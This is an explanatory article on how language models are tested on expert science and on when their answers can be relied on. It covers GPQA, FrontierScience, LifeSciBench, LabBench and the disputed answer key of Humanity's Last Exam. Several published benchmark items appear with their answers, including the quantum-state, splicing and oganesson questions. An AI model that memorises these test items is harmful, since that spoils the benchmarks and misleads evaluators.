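# Testing language models on expert science, and deciding when their answers can be relied on

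## Capability, reliability and reliance

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. On many written tests in physics, chemistry and biology, the best models now do as well as specialists or better. Laboratories and companies would like to act on the models' replies, for example when picking a compound or clearing a procedure as safe. They cannot tell from a test score alone whether they can do this without checking each reply.

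People usually score language models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the scores to compare the models.

### GPQA, from 39% to 96%

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), one of the best-known science benchmarks, in November 2023. "Google-proof" means that a search engine should not be enough to find the answers. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Other specialists in the same field answered the questions as a check. Rein and colleagues reported that these experts got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, after spending more than half an hour per question with web access.

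*GPQA Diamond* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, reprints a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose which of four energy gaps would let an experimenter clearly tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a spread of energies roughly equal to the reduced Planck constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, the spread is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the gap of 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is wide enough. Anyone can look up the formula, but the test-taker has to recognize that it applies. To test a model, Vals AI sends it the question with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase containing one letter. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of answers that match.

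Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule favours questions that are hard for non-experts and have an answer that experts agree on.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which announces a newer benchmark, FrontierScience, reports GPQA scores for two of the company's models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, compared with about 70% for experts, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

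That 70% is one of several expert scores in use. The 65% is for the full set of questions, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of an independent testing company, lists it beside the 198 Diamond questions. In 2024 OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, uses 81.2%, the score of expert validators. This figure probably overstates the validators' accuracy, because questions were chosen for Diamond partly because validators had answered them correctly. The choice of expert score only slightly changes the date at which models overtook the experts. OpenAI's o1 passed the recruited PhDs in September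 2024 with 77%, and its o3 passed the validators at the end of that year with 88%.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77% overall, but 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. A chemist relying on the overall score would have overestimated the model, which missed about a third of the chemistry questions. OpenAI warned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve.

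By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' page, 96.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 95.3%. The difference is two answers out of 198, and Vals AI measured the same Gemini model almost a point lower, at 94.4%. Scores this close to 100% no longer distinguish the leading models. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations, and the research group Epoch AI called it "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

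### Right once and right every time

GPQA measures capability, which is what a model can do, usually reported as the share of tasks it gets right. A model that names the correct product for 92 of 100 test reactions has shown that it can predict reactions. Reliability is how consistently a model gets things right across repeats, rewordings and conditions, and how well it signals when it may be wrong. The reaction model is reliable if it names the same correct product each time a chemist repeats the question, whether the chemist writes the solvent as "DMF" or "dimethylformamide", and if it gives a warning on the reactions it tends to get wrong.

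Models with similar capability scores can differ in reliability. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks that require reading a scientific image, running each task three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three runs, compared with 63% for Astra. On roughly 30% of the tasks, a Kimi user would therefore have received a right or wrong answer depending on the run. Astra, at the same setting, scores 96.1% on GPQA Diamond. The gap between 96% and 63% comes partly from the different tasks and partly from the stricter requirement that a model succeed in all three runs, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

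In one of these tasks the model had to find a numbered protein spot on a gel, a slab in which proteins separate by size, and read off the protein's approximate weight. Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range within six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed images 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and gave the wrong range. Judging from its notes, it seems to have measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot beside it. A reader could easily have trusted the wrong answer more than the right one because of its long record of checks.

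Asking a model the same question several times exposes only the errors that change from run to run. OpenAI had o1 answer each Diamond question 64 times and scored the most common answer. The overall score rose from 77.3% to 78.0%, while the biology score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. Most of o1's errors must therefore have been ones it would repeat if asked again.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into parts that testers can measure separately. Their subject is agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as code, files and web search, but the parts apply to single answers too:

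- Consistency is whether the same task, run again under the same conditions, turns out the same way.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when someone rephrases the instruction, when data arrive in another format or when a tool fails.
- Predictability is whether the model's stated confidence tells successes from failures.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how much damage the failures do.

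Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. A model that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds in two of three runs scores only 0.11, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that always fails also scores 1, because they wanted measures that do not simply repeat the accuracy score. A good consistency score therefore means little without an accuracy score beside it. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They left safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average well.

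Predictability depends largely on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model states 80% confidence in each of a hundred predicted melting points, about eighty should be correct. A user who can trust the stated confidence knows which answers to check first. If a model is 92% accurate but gives no usable confidence, eight answers in every hundred are wrong and the user has no indication of which ones.

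### Ten answers in a row

Scientific work usually requires more than one answer. A synthesis plan may depend on ten judgements, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent (one error doesn't change the chance of another), then the chance that all *n* answers are right is *pⁿ*. At 92% per answer, that chance is about 43% for ten answers and 19% for twenty.

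| Single answer right | Ten in a row | Twenty in a row | Fifty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 43% | 19% | 2% |
| 96.3% | 69% | 47% | 15% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The second row uses the best GPQA Diamond score of autumn 2026. The gain of 4.3 percentage points, from 92% to 96.3%, more than doubles the chance of getting twenty answers right in a row, but that chance is still below half. To get all twenty right nine times out of ten, a model would need about 99.5% accuracy on each answer.

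All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is convenient but probably false. Without that assumption, 92% accuracy per answer is compatible with anything from a 20% to a 92% chance that all ten answers in a chain are right. If errors always occur together, so that the model gets every answer wrong in 8% of chains and none wrong in the rest, all ten are right 92% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same chain, each error affects a different chain, and the figure drops to 20% (100% minus ten times 8%).

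Real errors tend to cluster on particular tasks. If all the VIALS-AA tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, a model that solved three-quarters of them at least once would have a success rate of 37% per run and would solve only about 5% in all three. Kimi solved 45% in all three, because it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly at all. A laboratory whose work falls among the easy tasks will therefore see longer chains without an error than the table predicts, and one whose work falls among the hard tasks will see shorter ones.

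There is also evidence that a model's errors make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks, supplying the knowledge and the plan so that the model only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, though letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy drops quickly over long sequences even when every step is easy. Where this happens, multiplying together the accuracies of isolated answers overestimates accuracy on the whole task.

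Other factors may make a chain of steps more reliable than the 43% suggests. GPQA's writers aimed for difficult questions, while many laboratory steps are routine. A later step may also reveal an earlier error, as when a calculated yield exceeds 100%, and Epoch AI suspects that models are better at catching their mistakes during a larger task than in a first reply. The 43% is therefore best read as a warning about averages, not a forecast for a particular chain, which would require testing that chain from beginning to end.

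### A laboratory with a thousand procedures

Reliance means acting on a model's answer, with or without checking it first. A biologist who orders DNA primers that a model designed is relying on it, though less so if she first checks them against the genome. Whether reliance is sensible depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious an error would be. In a high-stakes use, such as choosing the first dose of a new drug for human volunteers, a wrong answer can injure someone, waste scarce resources or lead to a bad decision that is hard to undo.

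Suppose a chemistry laboratory writes plans for 1,000 procedures a year, each listing the substances, amounts, temperatures and order of steps. A safety officer currently reads every plan for hazards, such as a step that would send nitric acid into a waste bottle containing organic solvent. The laboratory is considering using a language model for this screening. The model could check each plan first, with the officer still reading the plan and the model's comments, or it could replace the officer, so that any plan it clears is carried out without the officer reading it.

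Suppose the model judges 92% of the plans correctly. (No GPQA score shows that it would, since GPQA contains no laboratory's procedures.) It would then misjudge 80 plans a year. Some would be harmless plans that it flagged, which would delay work by an afternoon, and others would be dangerous plans that it cleared. The 92% figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, and the number of dangerous plans cleared matters far more to the laboratory.

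If each plan instead calls for ten separate hazard judgements, and the model is 92% accurate on each, the earlier arithmetic applies. With independent errors, the model would get all ten judgements right for about 430 of the 1,000 plans. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 200 to 920.

The model is equally capable in both arrangements. When the officer still reads, a trained person has a chance to catch a hazard that the model misses, provided the officer keeps reading as carefully as before. When the model works alone, that hazard reaches whoever carries out the procedure. The same score might therefore be high enough to justify the first arrangement but far too low to justify the second.

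To decide how far to rely on a model, a laboratory would first pick test tasks that resemble its own procedures, check the answer key and the grader, and see how human experts do on the same tasks. It would then examine the model's confidence and its rare but dangerous errors, test it as an agent if it will carry out research steps itself, and test the people who will work with it.

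## Choosing tasks that stand for the work

A test can inform a decision only if success on its tasks would be evidence about that decision. The chemistry laboratory is considering two arrangements, which call for different tests. If the safety officer keeps reading every plan, the laboratory needs to know whether the model's comments identify hazards the officer would otherwise miss. Good tasks for this would be old plans in which an officer overlooked a hazard. If the model will clear plans alone, the laboratory needs to know how often it would clear a dangerous one, and the tasks should resemble the plans the officer receives in an ordinary year.

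Tasks also have to match the work in what the model receives, what it must produce and what counts as success. Suppose the laboratory tests the model only on typed plans, and the model judges 92% of them correctly. But 600 of the year's 1,000 plans come with a scanned data sheet or a drawing of the apparatus, and the model judges only 80% of those correctly. It would then misjudge 32 of the 400 typed plans and 120 of the other 600, a total of 152 errors a year instead of the 80 the laboratory expected.

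### Picking an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions like GPQA's are the easiest to mark. They test whether a model can recognise the right answer among wrong ones, but a scientist with a real problem has no list of options to pick from. Guessing also raises scores. If a model can answer a share *k* of four-option questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA corresponds to answering about 19% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-5.2's 92% to about 89%. If a model can always rule out two wrong options, its guesses are right half the time, and it needs to answer only 84% of the questions without guessing to score 92%.

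Short-answer questions give the model no options to choose from and are still easy to mark. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on both short-answer questions and open research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. For the short-answer part, called Olympiad, OpenAI worked with 42 people who had won medals at international science olympiads or coached national teams to write new problems. Each answer is a number, an algebraic expression or a short phrase.

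One of the biology problems describes an experiment on human cells. After treatment with one drug, a gene's RNA gives a product about 2,000 bases long, instead of the 2,300 predicted from the gene's sequence. When the researchers add a second drug, most of the product has the predicted length. The model has to name the process that mainly drives the change in splicing, the cutting and rejoining of RNA. The accepted answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene into RNA. This format tests exact problem solving and leaves little room for dispute about the mark, but it doesn't show whether the model reached the answer by sound reasoning. The problem also includes all the information needed to solve it, which is rare in laboratory work.

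The Research part has open problems written by 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors in their own fields. They aimed for problems that would take a researcher at least three to five hours. In one, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring of a phthalocyanine, a type of dye, alters the molecule's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and how a chemist could make the change. No single phrase could answer this, so each problem has a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria that add up to ten points. An answer might earn one point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives little control over those nitrogen positions, or half a point for mentioning the method's limits more vaguely. Seven or more points count as success. Another model, GPT-5, awards the points, so the score also depends on how well GPT-5 marks.

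In scores from January 2026, GPT-5.2 got 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 76% on Olympiad, and the older GPT-5 tied GPT-5.2 on Research. Several stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.2 also scored 92% on GPQA, which has a different format, so the same model can look nearly perfect, good or poor depending on the tasks.

The two parts differ in too many other ways for the gap between 77% and 25% to show how far passing exams is from doing research. An answer worth six and a half points out of ten fails on Research. Wang and colleagues expect marking there to be noisier, so even excellent answers may not all pass. They also didn't test any human experts, so nobody knows whether 25% is a bad result on problems this long and specialised. The public Research set has only 60 problems. Wang and colleagues ran each model on them 30 times, which averages out the luck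 of a single run, but the choice of problems alone could still move a score of 25% by up to 11 points either way.

When GPT-5.2 could use more text to reason before answering, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad part and from 18% to 25% on the Research part. But OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on Research at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, so a laboratory should test a model at the setting it will use.

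Even the Research problems leave out much of scientific work. They set the question to investigate in advance, contain no images, and require no physical experiments.

### Requests with files attached

Scientists often send a colleague a question along with a spreadsheet, a gel image or a sequence file. Liu, Ho and colleagues built 750 tasks of this kind for *LifeSciBench*, which OpenAI released in June 2026. They first surveyed scientists about the work they do most often. Then 173 scientists, all with PhDs and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, wrote the tasks. Each task has a request in ordinary scientific language, any files it needs, and a rubric with 25 criteria on average. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and in 98% of their ratings they agreed that the tasks reflected real life-science work.

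The model may browse the web, but it answers only once and can't ask what the scientist meant. It passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, did best and passed 36.1%. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23.6%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 passed 13.0%. On 171 tasks, no model passed even once. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a newer version from October, so the 36.1% is a June result.

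GPT-Rosalind's average hides large differences between types of task, and OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) breaks the pass rate down further than the paper does.

| Type of task | GPT-Rosalind's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Explaining findings to a given audience (only 9 tasks) | 71.1% |
| Linking laboratory evidence to patients and trials | 57.7% |
| All text-only tasks | 45.1% |
| All tasks with files or web links | 28.1% |
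| Answer is a designed DNA construct | 27.3% |
| Answer is an exact sequence or chemical structure | 24.0% |
| Answer is a number | 14.8% |

The overall score therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A little over half of the LifeSciBench tasks come with files or links, and the overall score is 36.1%. If the pass rates for tasks with and without them stayed the same, the score would be about 30% for a group with files or links in 90% of its requests, and about 43% for a group with them in 10%.

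Files may not cause the whole drop from 45.1% to 28.1%, because tasks with files could also be harder in other ways. A cleaner test would give the model the same task twice, once with the original file and once with the relevant contents typed out. But Liu and colleagues found that failures were most common where models had to extract information from large files or complex figures and then use it to make a decision, which suggests that the files do matter.

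The low pass rates for exact answers are also hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that a small slip in calculation or format can push an exact answer below the pass mark, while a slightly imprecise explanation would still pass. On sequences and structures, GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of the individual criteria but passed only 24.0% of whole tasks. A biologist who wants to order a piece of DNA should look at the lower figure, or perhaps a stricter measure.

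In one of the published tasks, the model has to design primers, short pieces of DNA, for joining three DNA fragments by a method called Golden Gate assembly. An enzyme leaves each fragment with a four-base overhang, and two fragments join properly only where their overhangs match. The model loses 6 of the full rubric's 100 points for a wrong overhang on one primer, or 8.5 if it repeats the mistake in its list of overhangs. A design with that one error would score above 90 and pass comfortably, even though the assembly would probably fail.

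Rubrics for tasks about judgement can also give too much weight to the wrong things. In another published task, a scientist describes an antibody against Alzheimer's disease that gave good results in mice carrying human immune cells in their brains, and asks whether this is enough evidence in a living animal to support the drug. The rubric has 72 points, mostly for naming limitations of the mice, such as what they can't show about immune cells outside the brain. Concluding that the evidence is insufficient is worth only 5 points, although a drug developer would care most about the recommendation. A model could list every limitation, recommend going ahead anyway and still earn 67 points, or 93%.

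So a pass on LifeSciBench means that an answer contained most of what experts wanted to see, not that someone could act on it. Failing answers can still be useful to a reader who checks them. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than a fifth of the time but averaged at least half the points. A laboratory that writes its own rubric can keep answers with serious omissions from passing by making some criteria compulsory. In the hazard screen, a model that describes nine minor risks well but overlooks the nitric acid going into the solvent waste should fail on that plan, however many points it earns.

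### Raw data from the bench

Biology benchmarks have been moving towards messier, more realistic material. Rodriques (2024) introduced *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories, for the research organisation FutureHouse. Most science tests at the time measured knowledge, but LAB-Bench was designed to test whether models could do tasks that research requires, such as extracting information from papers. The questions were mainly multiple choice, however. Its successor, LABBench2 (2026), has more than 1,900 tasks and covers much the same abilities. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses open answers in more realistic settings and includes patents, clinical trials and messy data. Models now have to find a fact and write it down instead of picking it from four options. LABBench2 is therefore better evidence of how well a model can do a research assistant's work, but because the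 tasks differ, a lower score on it than on LAB-Bench doesn't mean that the model has got worse.

Scientists select the figures they publish. They choose the clearest gel, crop it and leave the failed runs in a notebook. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the company built BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, because existing benchmarks rely on such published figures. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks that use raw data from wet labs, where people handle physical samples. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI worked with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, to create the tasks from real experiments. The model receives gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. It has to interpret them, notice errors and judge whether the evidence is strong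 enough for a conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available score on average, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This large gain closed about two-fifths of the gap between Sol's score and full marks. But OpenAI warned that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory. It said the model needs to improve at reading images, checking controls (the comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked) and using the context of the experiment.

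Two of Astra's errors illustrate these weaknesses. In one task, it had to choose a bacterial colony using PCR, a method that copies a stretch of DNA so that it shows up as a band on a gel. Astra correctly saw two patterns of bands on the gel, but it matched them to the wrong experimental identities and chose the wrong colony. It would have passed a test that only checked whether it could tell the patterns apart.

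In the other task, Astra had to count colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. The total makes the counting look better than it was, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. On a plate with 100 colonies, for example, a model that missed 10 and counted 22 empty spots would report 112. That total is accurate enough for a rough estimate of bacterial growth, but a robot that picks colonies from the model's coordinates would go to 22 empty spots.

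The right answer is hard to know with raw data, since the laboratory itself may have misread its gel. One solution is to use artificial data, as Li and Ho did in GeneBench, a set of long analysis tasks in genomics. They designed the data so that only one route of analysis leads to the correct number. Their harder version, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), covers the whole path from raw datasets through quality checks and statistical modelling to a decision on whether to go ahead. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes the judgement involved, such as deciding whether a pattern is biology or noise. Artificial data can test that judgement against a known answer, but they contain only the complications their makers thought of, and a real instrument may drift in ways nobody expected.

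A model's score can fall sharply when a task moves from simulation to real equipment. DeepTech also reports on AISLE, a project that connected models to automated laboratories. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimising mixtures in simulation and 16.46 on the physical equipment. A laboratory that plans to let a model run instruments would learn little from the simulated score.

### Choosing the next experiment

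All the tasks so far begin with a question that someone has already chosen. Much of a scientist's skill lies in deciding what to do next, when each experiment may take weeks. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tried to test this for the company Gamow Labs. (Their LabBench has no connection to LAB-Bench or LABBench2.)

The 20 tasks come from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics, and each is built around a decision a laboratory made. The model receives the records that existed at the time of the decision, without the laboratory's interpretation or choice, and has to commit to a next step. Biologists checked every task. Each answer is marked against 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Five models working as agents each attempted every task once.

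GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and Grok 4.7 met 29.6%. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. The agents largely failed on the same criteria, and 182 of the 406 were not met by any agent. Asking a second model would therefore have caught fewer errors than one might hope.

The agents were much better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, such as what a measurement represented, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. Opus met 9% of the 70 criteria about experiment design, the highest share of any agent. Astra met 3% of them, compared with about 48% of the remaining criteria. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

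In one task, the records described four treatments that kill cells. One compound switched on a signalling pathway called NF-κB early and much more strongly than the other three, but nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the cells to die or was just active while they died. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would settle this but ranked it second.

Reilly and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures came from missing knowledge or from unreasonable criteria. They added one sentence to each of five tasks in which every agent had got the main decision wrong. Each sentence directed attention to evidence Astra already had. For the cell-death task, it was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With these additions, Astra made the same choice as the laboratory in all five tasks, and its score on the cell-death task rose from 4 to 15 out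 of 20.

This is fairly good evidence that Astra had the biological knowledge it needed. Astra ran each hinted task only once, and Reilly and colleagues don't report a second run without the hint, so luck could explain a success or two. Five out of five is hard to put down to luck, given that all five agents had failed these decisions before. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and a scientist who knows which hint to give has already made much of the decision. Telling an agent to put the causal test first adds no biology, but it gives the agent the priority that the task was meant to test.

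A fairer version would set the advice beforehand. A laboratory could write a page of general rules, such as preferring the experiment that separates cause from coincidence, and give it to the model with a new set of tasks. If scores rose on those tasks too, the laboratory could keep the page in the model's instructions, and the weakness would matter much less in practice.

One of the hinted tasks has the same problem with points as LifeSciBench. The agents had to choose how to treat DNA with an enzyme that cuts it into fragments for sequencing. All five picked the condition whose most common fragment was longer, and ignored signs that a lot of the DNA was left uncut. With a hint to look at the whole range of fragment sizes, Astra switched to the laboratory's choice, which was the right one, but its score rose only from 35% to 40%.

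Twenty tasks are too few to support fine distinctions. The 95% interval around Astra's 40.8% runs from 34% to 48%, so its lead of 0.3 points over Opus is no evidence that it is the better agent. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take about 80 tasks. The 406 criteria don't solve this, because criteria from the same task tend to be met or missed together. An agent that misunderstands the project early on, for example, will miss many of them. The findings about design are even less certain, because the tasks that Reilly and colleagues class as design tasks have only 61 criteria in total, which at 20 to 22 per task means three tasks. Each agent also ran only once, so the scores can't show how often it would reach the same decision again.

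Scoring agents against the laboratory's decision also assumes that the decision was correct. A team may choose an experiment because it already has the reagents or because a student needs a result by June. An agent that chooses a different experiment could be wrong, or it could have the better idea. The contrast between interpreting and choosing is probably real, because it is large and appears across all five agents, but part of it may arise because choices have more than one defensible answer.

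### Whose test, and which tasks survive

The companies that build these tests often have an interest in the results.

| Benchmark | Builder | Tasks | Highest score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, Olympiad | OpenAI | 100 public | GPT-5.2, 77% of problems |
| FrontierScience, Research | OpenAI | 60 public | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, 25% of problems |
| LifeSciBench | OpenAI with Tacit Labs | 750 | GPT-Rosalind, 36.1% of tasks |
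| BioBasicsBench | OpenAI with Ligo | 100 | GPT-6 Astra, 66.7% of available score |
| LabBench | Gamow Labs | 20 | GPT-6 Astra, 40.8% of criteria |

(The percentages measure different things, so a higher one doesn't mean an easier test.)

An OpenAI model leads every row, and OpenAI built all but one of the tests. Liu and colleagues disclose this and advise readers to take it into account. A developer that designs a test decides which skills matter, and has probably worked on the same skills in its models, even if no test question enters the training data. The choice of competitors also matters. LifeSciBench compared three OpenAI models with one each from Google and xAI and none from Anthropic, whose Opus 5.5 tied with OpenAI's best model on the one test that OpenAI didn't build. Gamow Labs has a different interest, because it offers to produce such tasks for partners, and a test that the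 best models fail is good advertising for that service.

Builders also tend to remove easy tasks. For FrontierScience, OpenAI's scientists had to change any Olympiad question that the company's internal models answered correctly, and they dropped or reworked Research problems on which those models scored well. Wang and colleagues expect this to put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage relative to others. Gamow Labs likewise reworked tasks that a model passed trivially. Removing easy tasks makes sense for measuring progress, since a test that every model passes can't show improvement, but it makes the scores a poor guide to ordinary work.

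Suppose a model can do 80 of a laboratory's 100 typical tasks, and a test builder keeps only the 20 it can't do. A newer model that solves 10 of those 20 scores 50% on the test. But if it can still do everything the old model could, it can do 90 of the laboratory's 100 tasks. Someone who read the 50% as a success rate for daily work would badly underestimate the newer model.

The chemistry laboratory should therefore include the easy plans in its own test. It could draw 200 of last year's plans at random and give them to the model with their scans and drawings, exactly as the officer received them. If the model judged 184 correctly, it would score 92%, and its true accuracy on such plans would probably be between 88% and 96%. At 1,000 plans a year, that would mean about 40 to 120 errors annually. This estimate requires the laboratory to know the right judgement for each of the 200 plans.

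## Checking the answer key and the grader

A benchmark score measures how often a model's answers match what the test's makers believe is right. If that belief is wrong, or the marking is careless, the score is misleading even when the tasks resemble the real work. The chemistry laboratory would take its answer key from the safety officer's past decisions on the 200 plans. If the officer once cleared a dangerous plan by mistake, a model that correctly flags the hazard would lose a mark.

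### Questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is one of the best-documented cases of a faulty answer key in a science test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in early 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the two organisations and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes how they built it. The exam has 2,500 questions, 7% of them in chemistry and 11% in biology and medicine. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short answer.

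Each contributor submitted a question with an answer and a written solution. Anyone whose question was accepted for the exam could become a co-author of the paper, and the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question before a person reviewed it. A short-answer question went forward only if all the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the contributor's. About 13,000 questions got through, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. But the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. According to The Decoder's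 *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong keys. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong key. If the models fail 20% of the 950 questions with correct keys, 190 of those are kept. On the other 50, a model passes only if it repeats the contributor's mistake, so a correct answer counts as a failure. If the models fail 95% of these, about 48 are kept. The filtered test then has about 238 questions, and about 20% of them have a wrong key.

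Suppose a share *w* of the draft questions have a wrong key, and models fail a share *s* of the sound questions and a share *b* of the wrong-key questions. If the filter keeps only the questions that models fail, the share of wrong keys among them is *wb* / (*wb* + (1 − *w*)*s*). Filtering with better models increases this share, because it removes more of the sound questions and hardly any of the wrong-key ones.

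| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong keys before filtering | Wrong keys after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |

OpenAI's scientists changed the FrontierScience Olympiad questions that the company's models answered correctly, which created the same risk of favoring questions with wrong answers in the key. GPQA Diamond reduced this risk by including a question only if the expert validators reached the same answer as its writer, since two specialists working separately rarely arrive at the same wrong answer.

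### Auditing the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. For about 93 of them (29% ± 3.7 percentage points), it found published work that directly contradicted the official answer. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

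One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The key gives oganesson, so a chemist who answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would get no marks. In the forum thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus cites this as a question written to trick people. Physicists first made oganesson in an accelerator in 2002, and its atoms decay in about a millisecond, so for almost all of that year the Earth probably contained none. Calculations also predict that it would be a solid at room temperature.

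FutureHouse combined independent experts with Crow, its AI agent for finding and reading scientific papers. Few people could search the literature on hundreds of narrow topics by hand, so the agent made a full audit practical. Relying on the agent also affected what counted as an error. A literature search can find a paper that contradicts the key, but the paper may be wrong. And if a contributor based a question on unpublished experiments, as HLE allowed, there may be no paper that supports the answer. FutureHouse also builds such agents, so it benefits from an audit that shows them to be useful. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a second audit, but it doesn't make the oganesson answer more defensible.

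The HLE organisers replied with lower figures. Before release, they had asked students from top American universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. They used the first sample to find common faults and revise similar questions. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. After FutureHouse's audit, they reported a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several experts examined each question and its author could respond. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if they counted every question that at least one expert disputed, which is close to FutureHouse's 29%.

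So the rule for settling disputes explains much of the gap. The organisers argue that a lone reviewer often lacks an important fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper. This is plausible, and even a low rate of mistaken objections can affect many questions. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 3% of sound questions, a rule that flags a question after a single objection will flag about 9% of the sound ones. But a rule that requires consensus can miss real errors, especially when the question's author, who has a stake in it, takes part in the discussion.

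The organisers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and that outside reviewers wrongly looked for an answer that would be correct regardless of the other options. This may be a fair defence of the exam, but it makes the exam weaker evidence that a model's answers can be relied on in the laboratory, because a chemist who acts on an answer needs it to be true, and the most plausible of five options may still be false.

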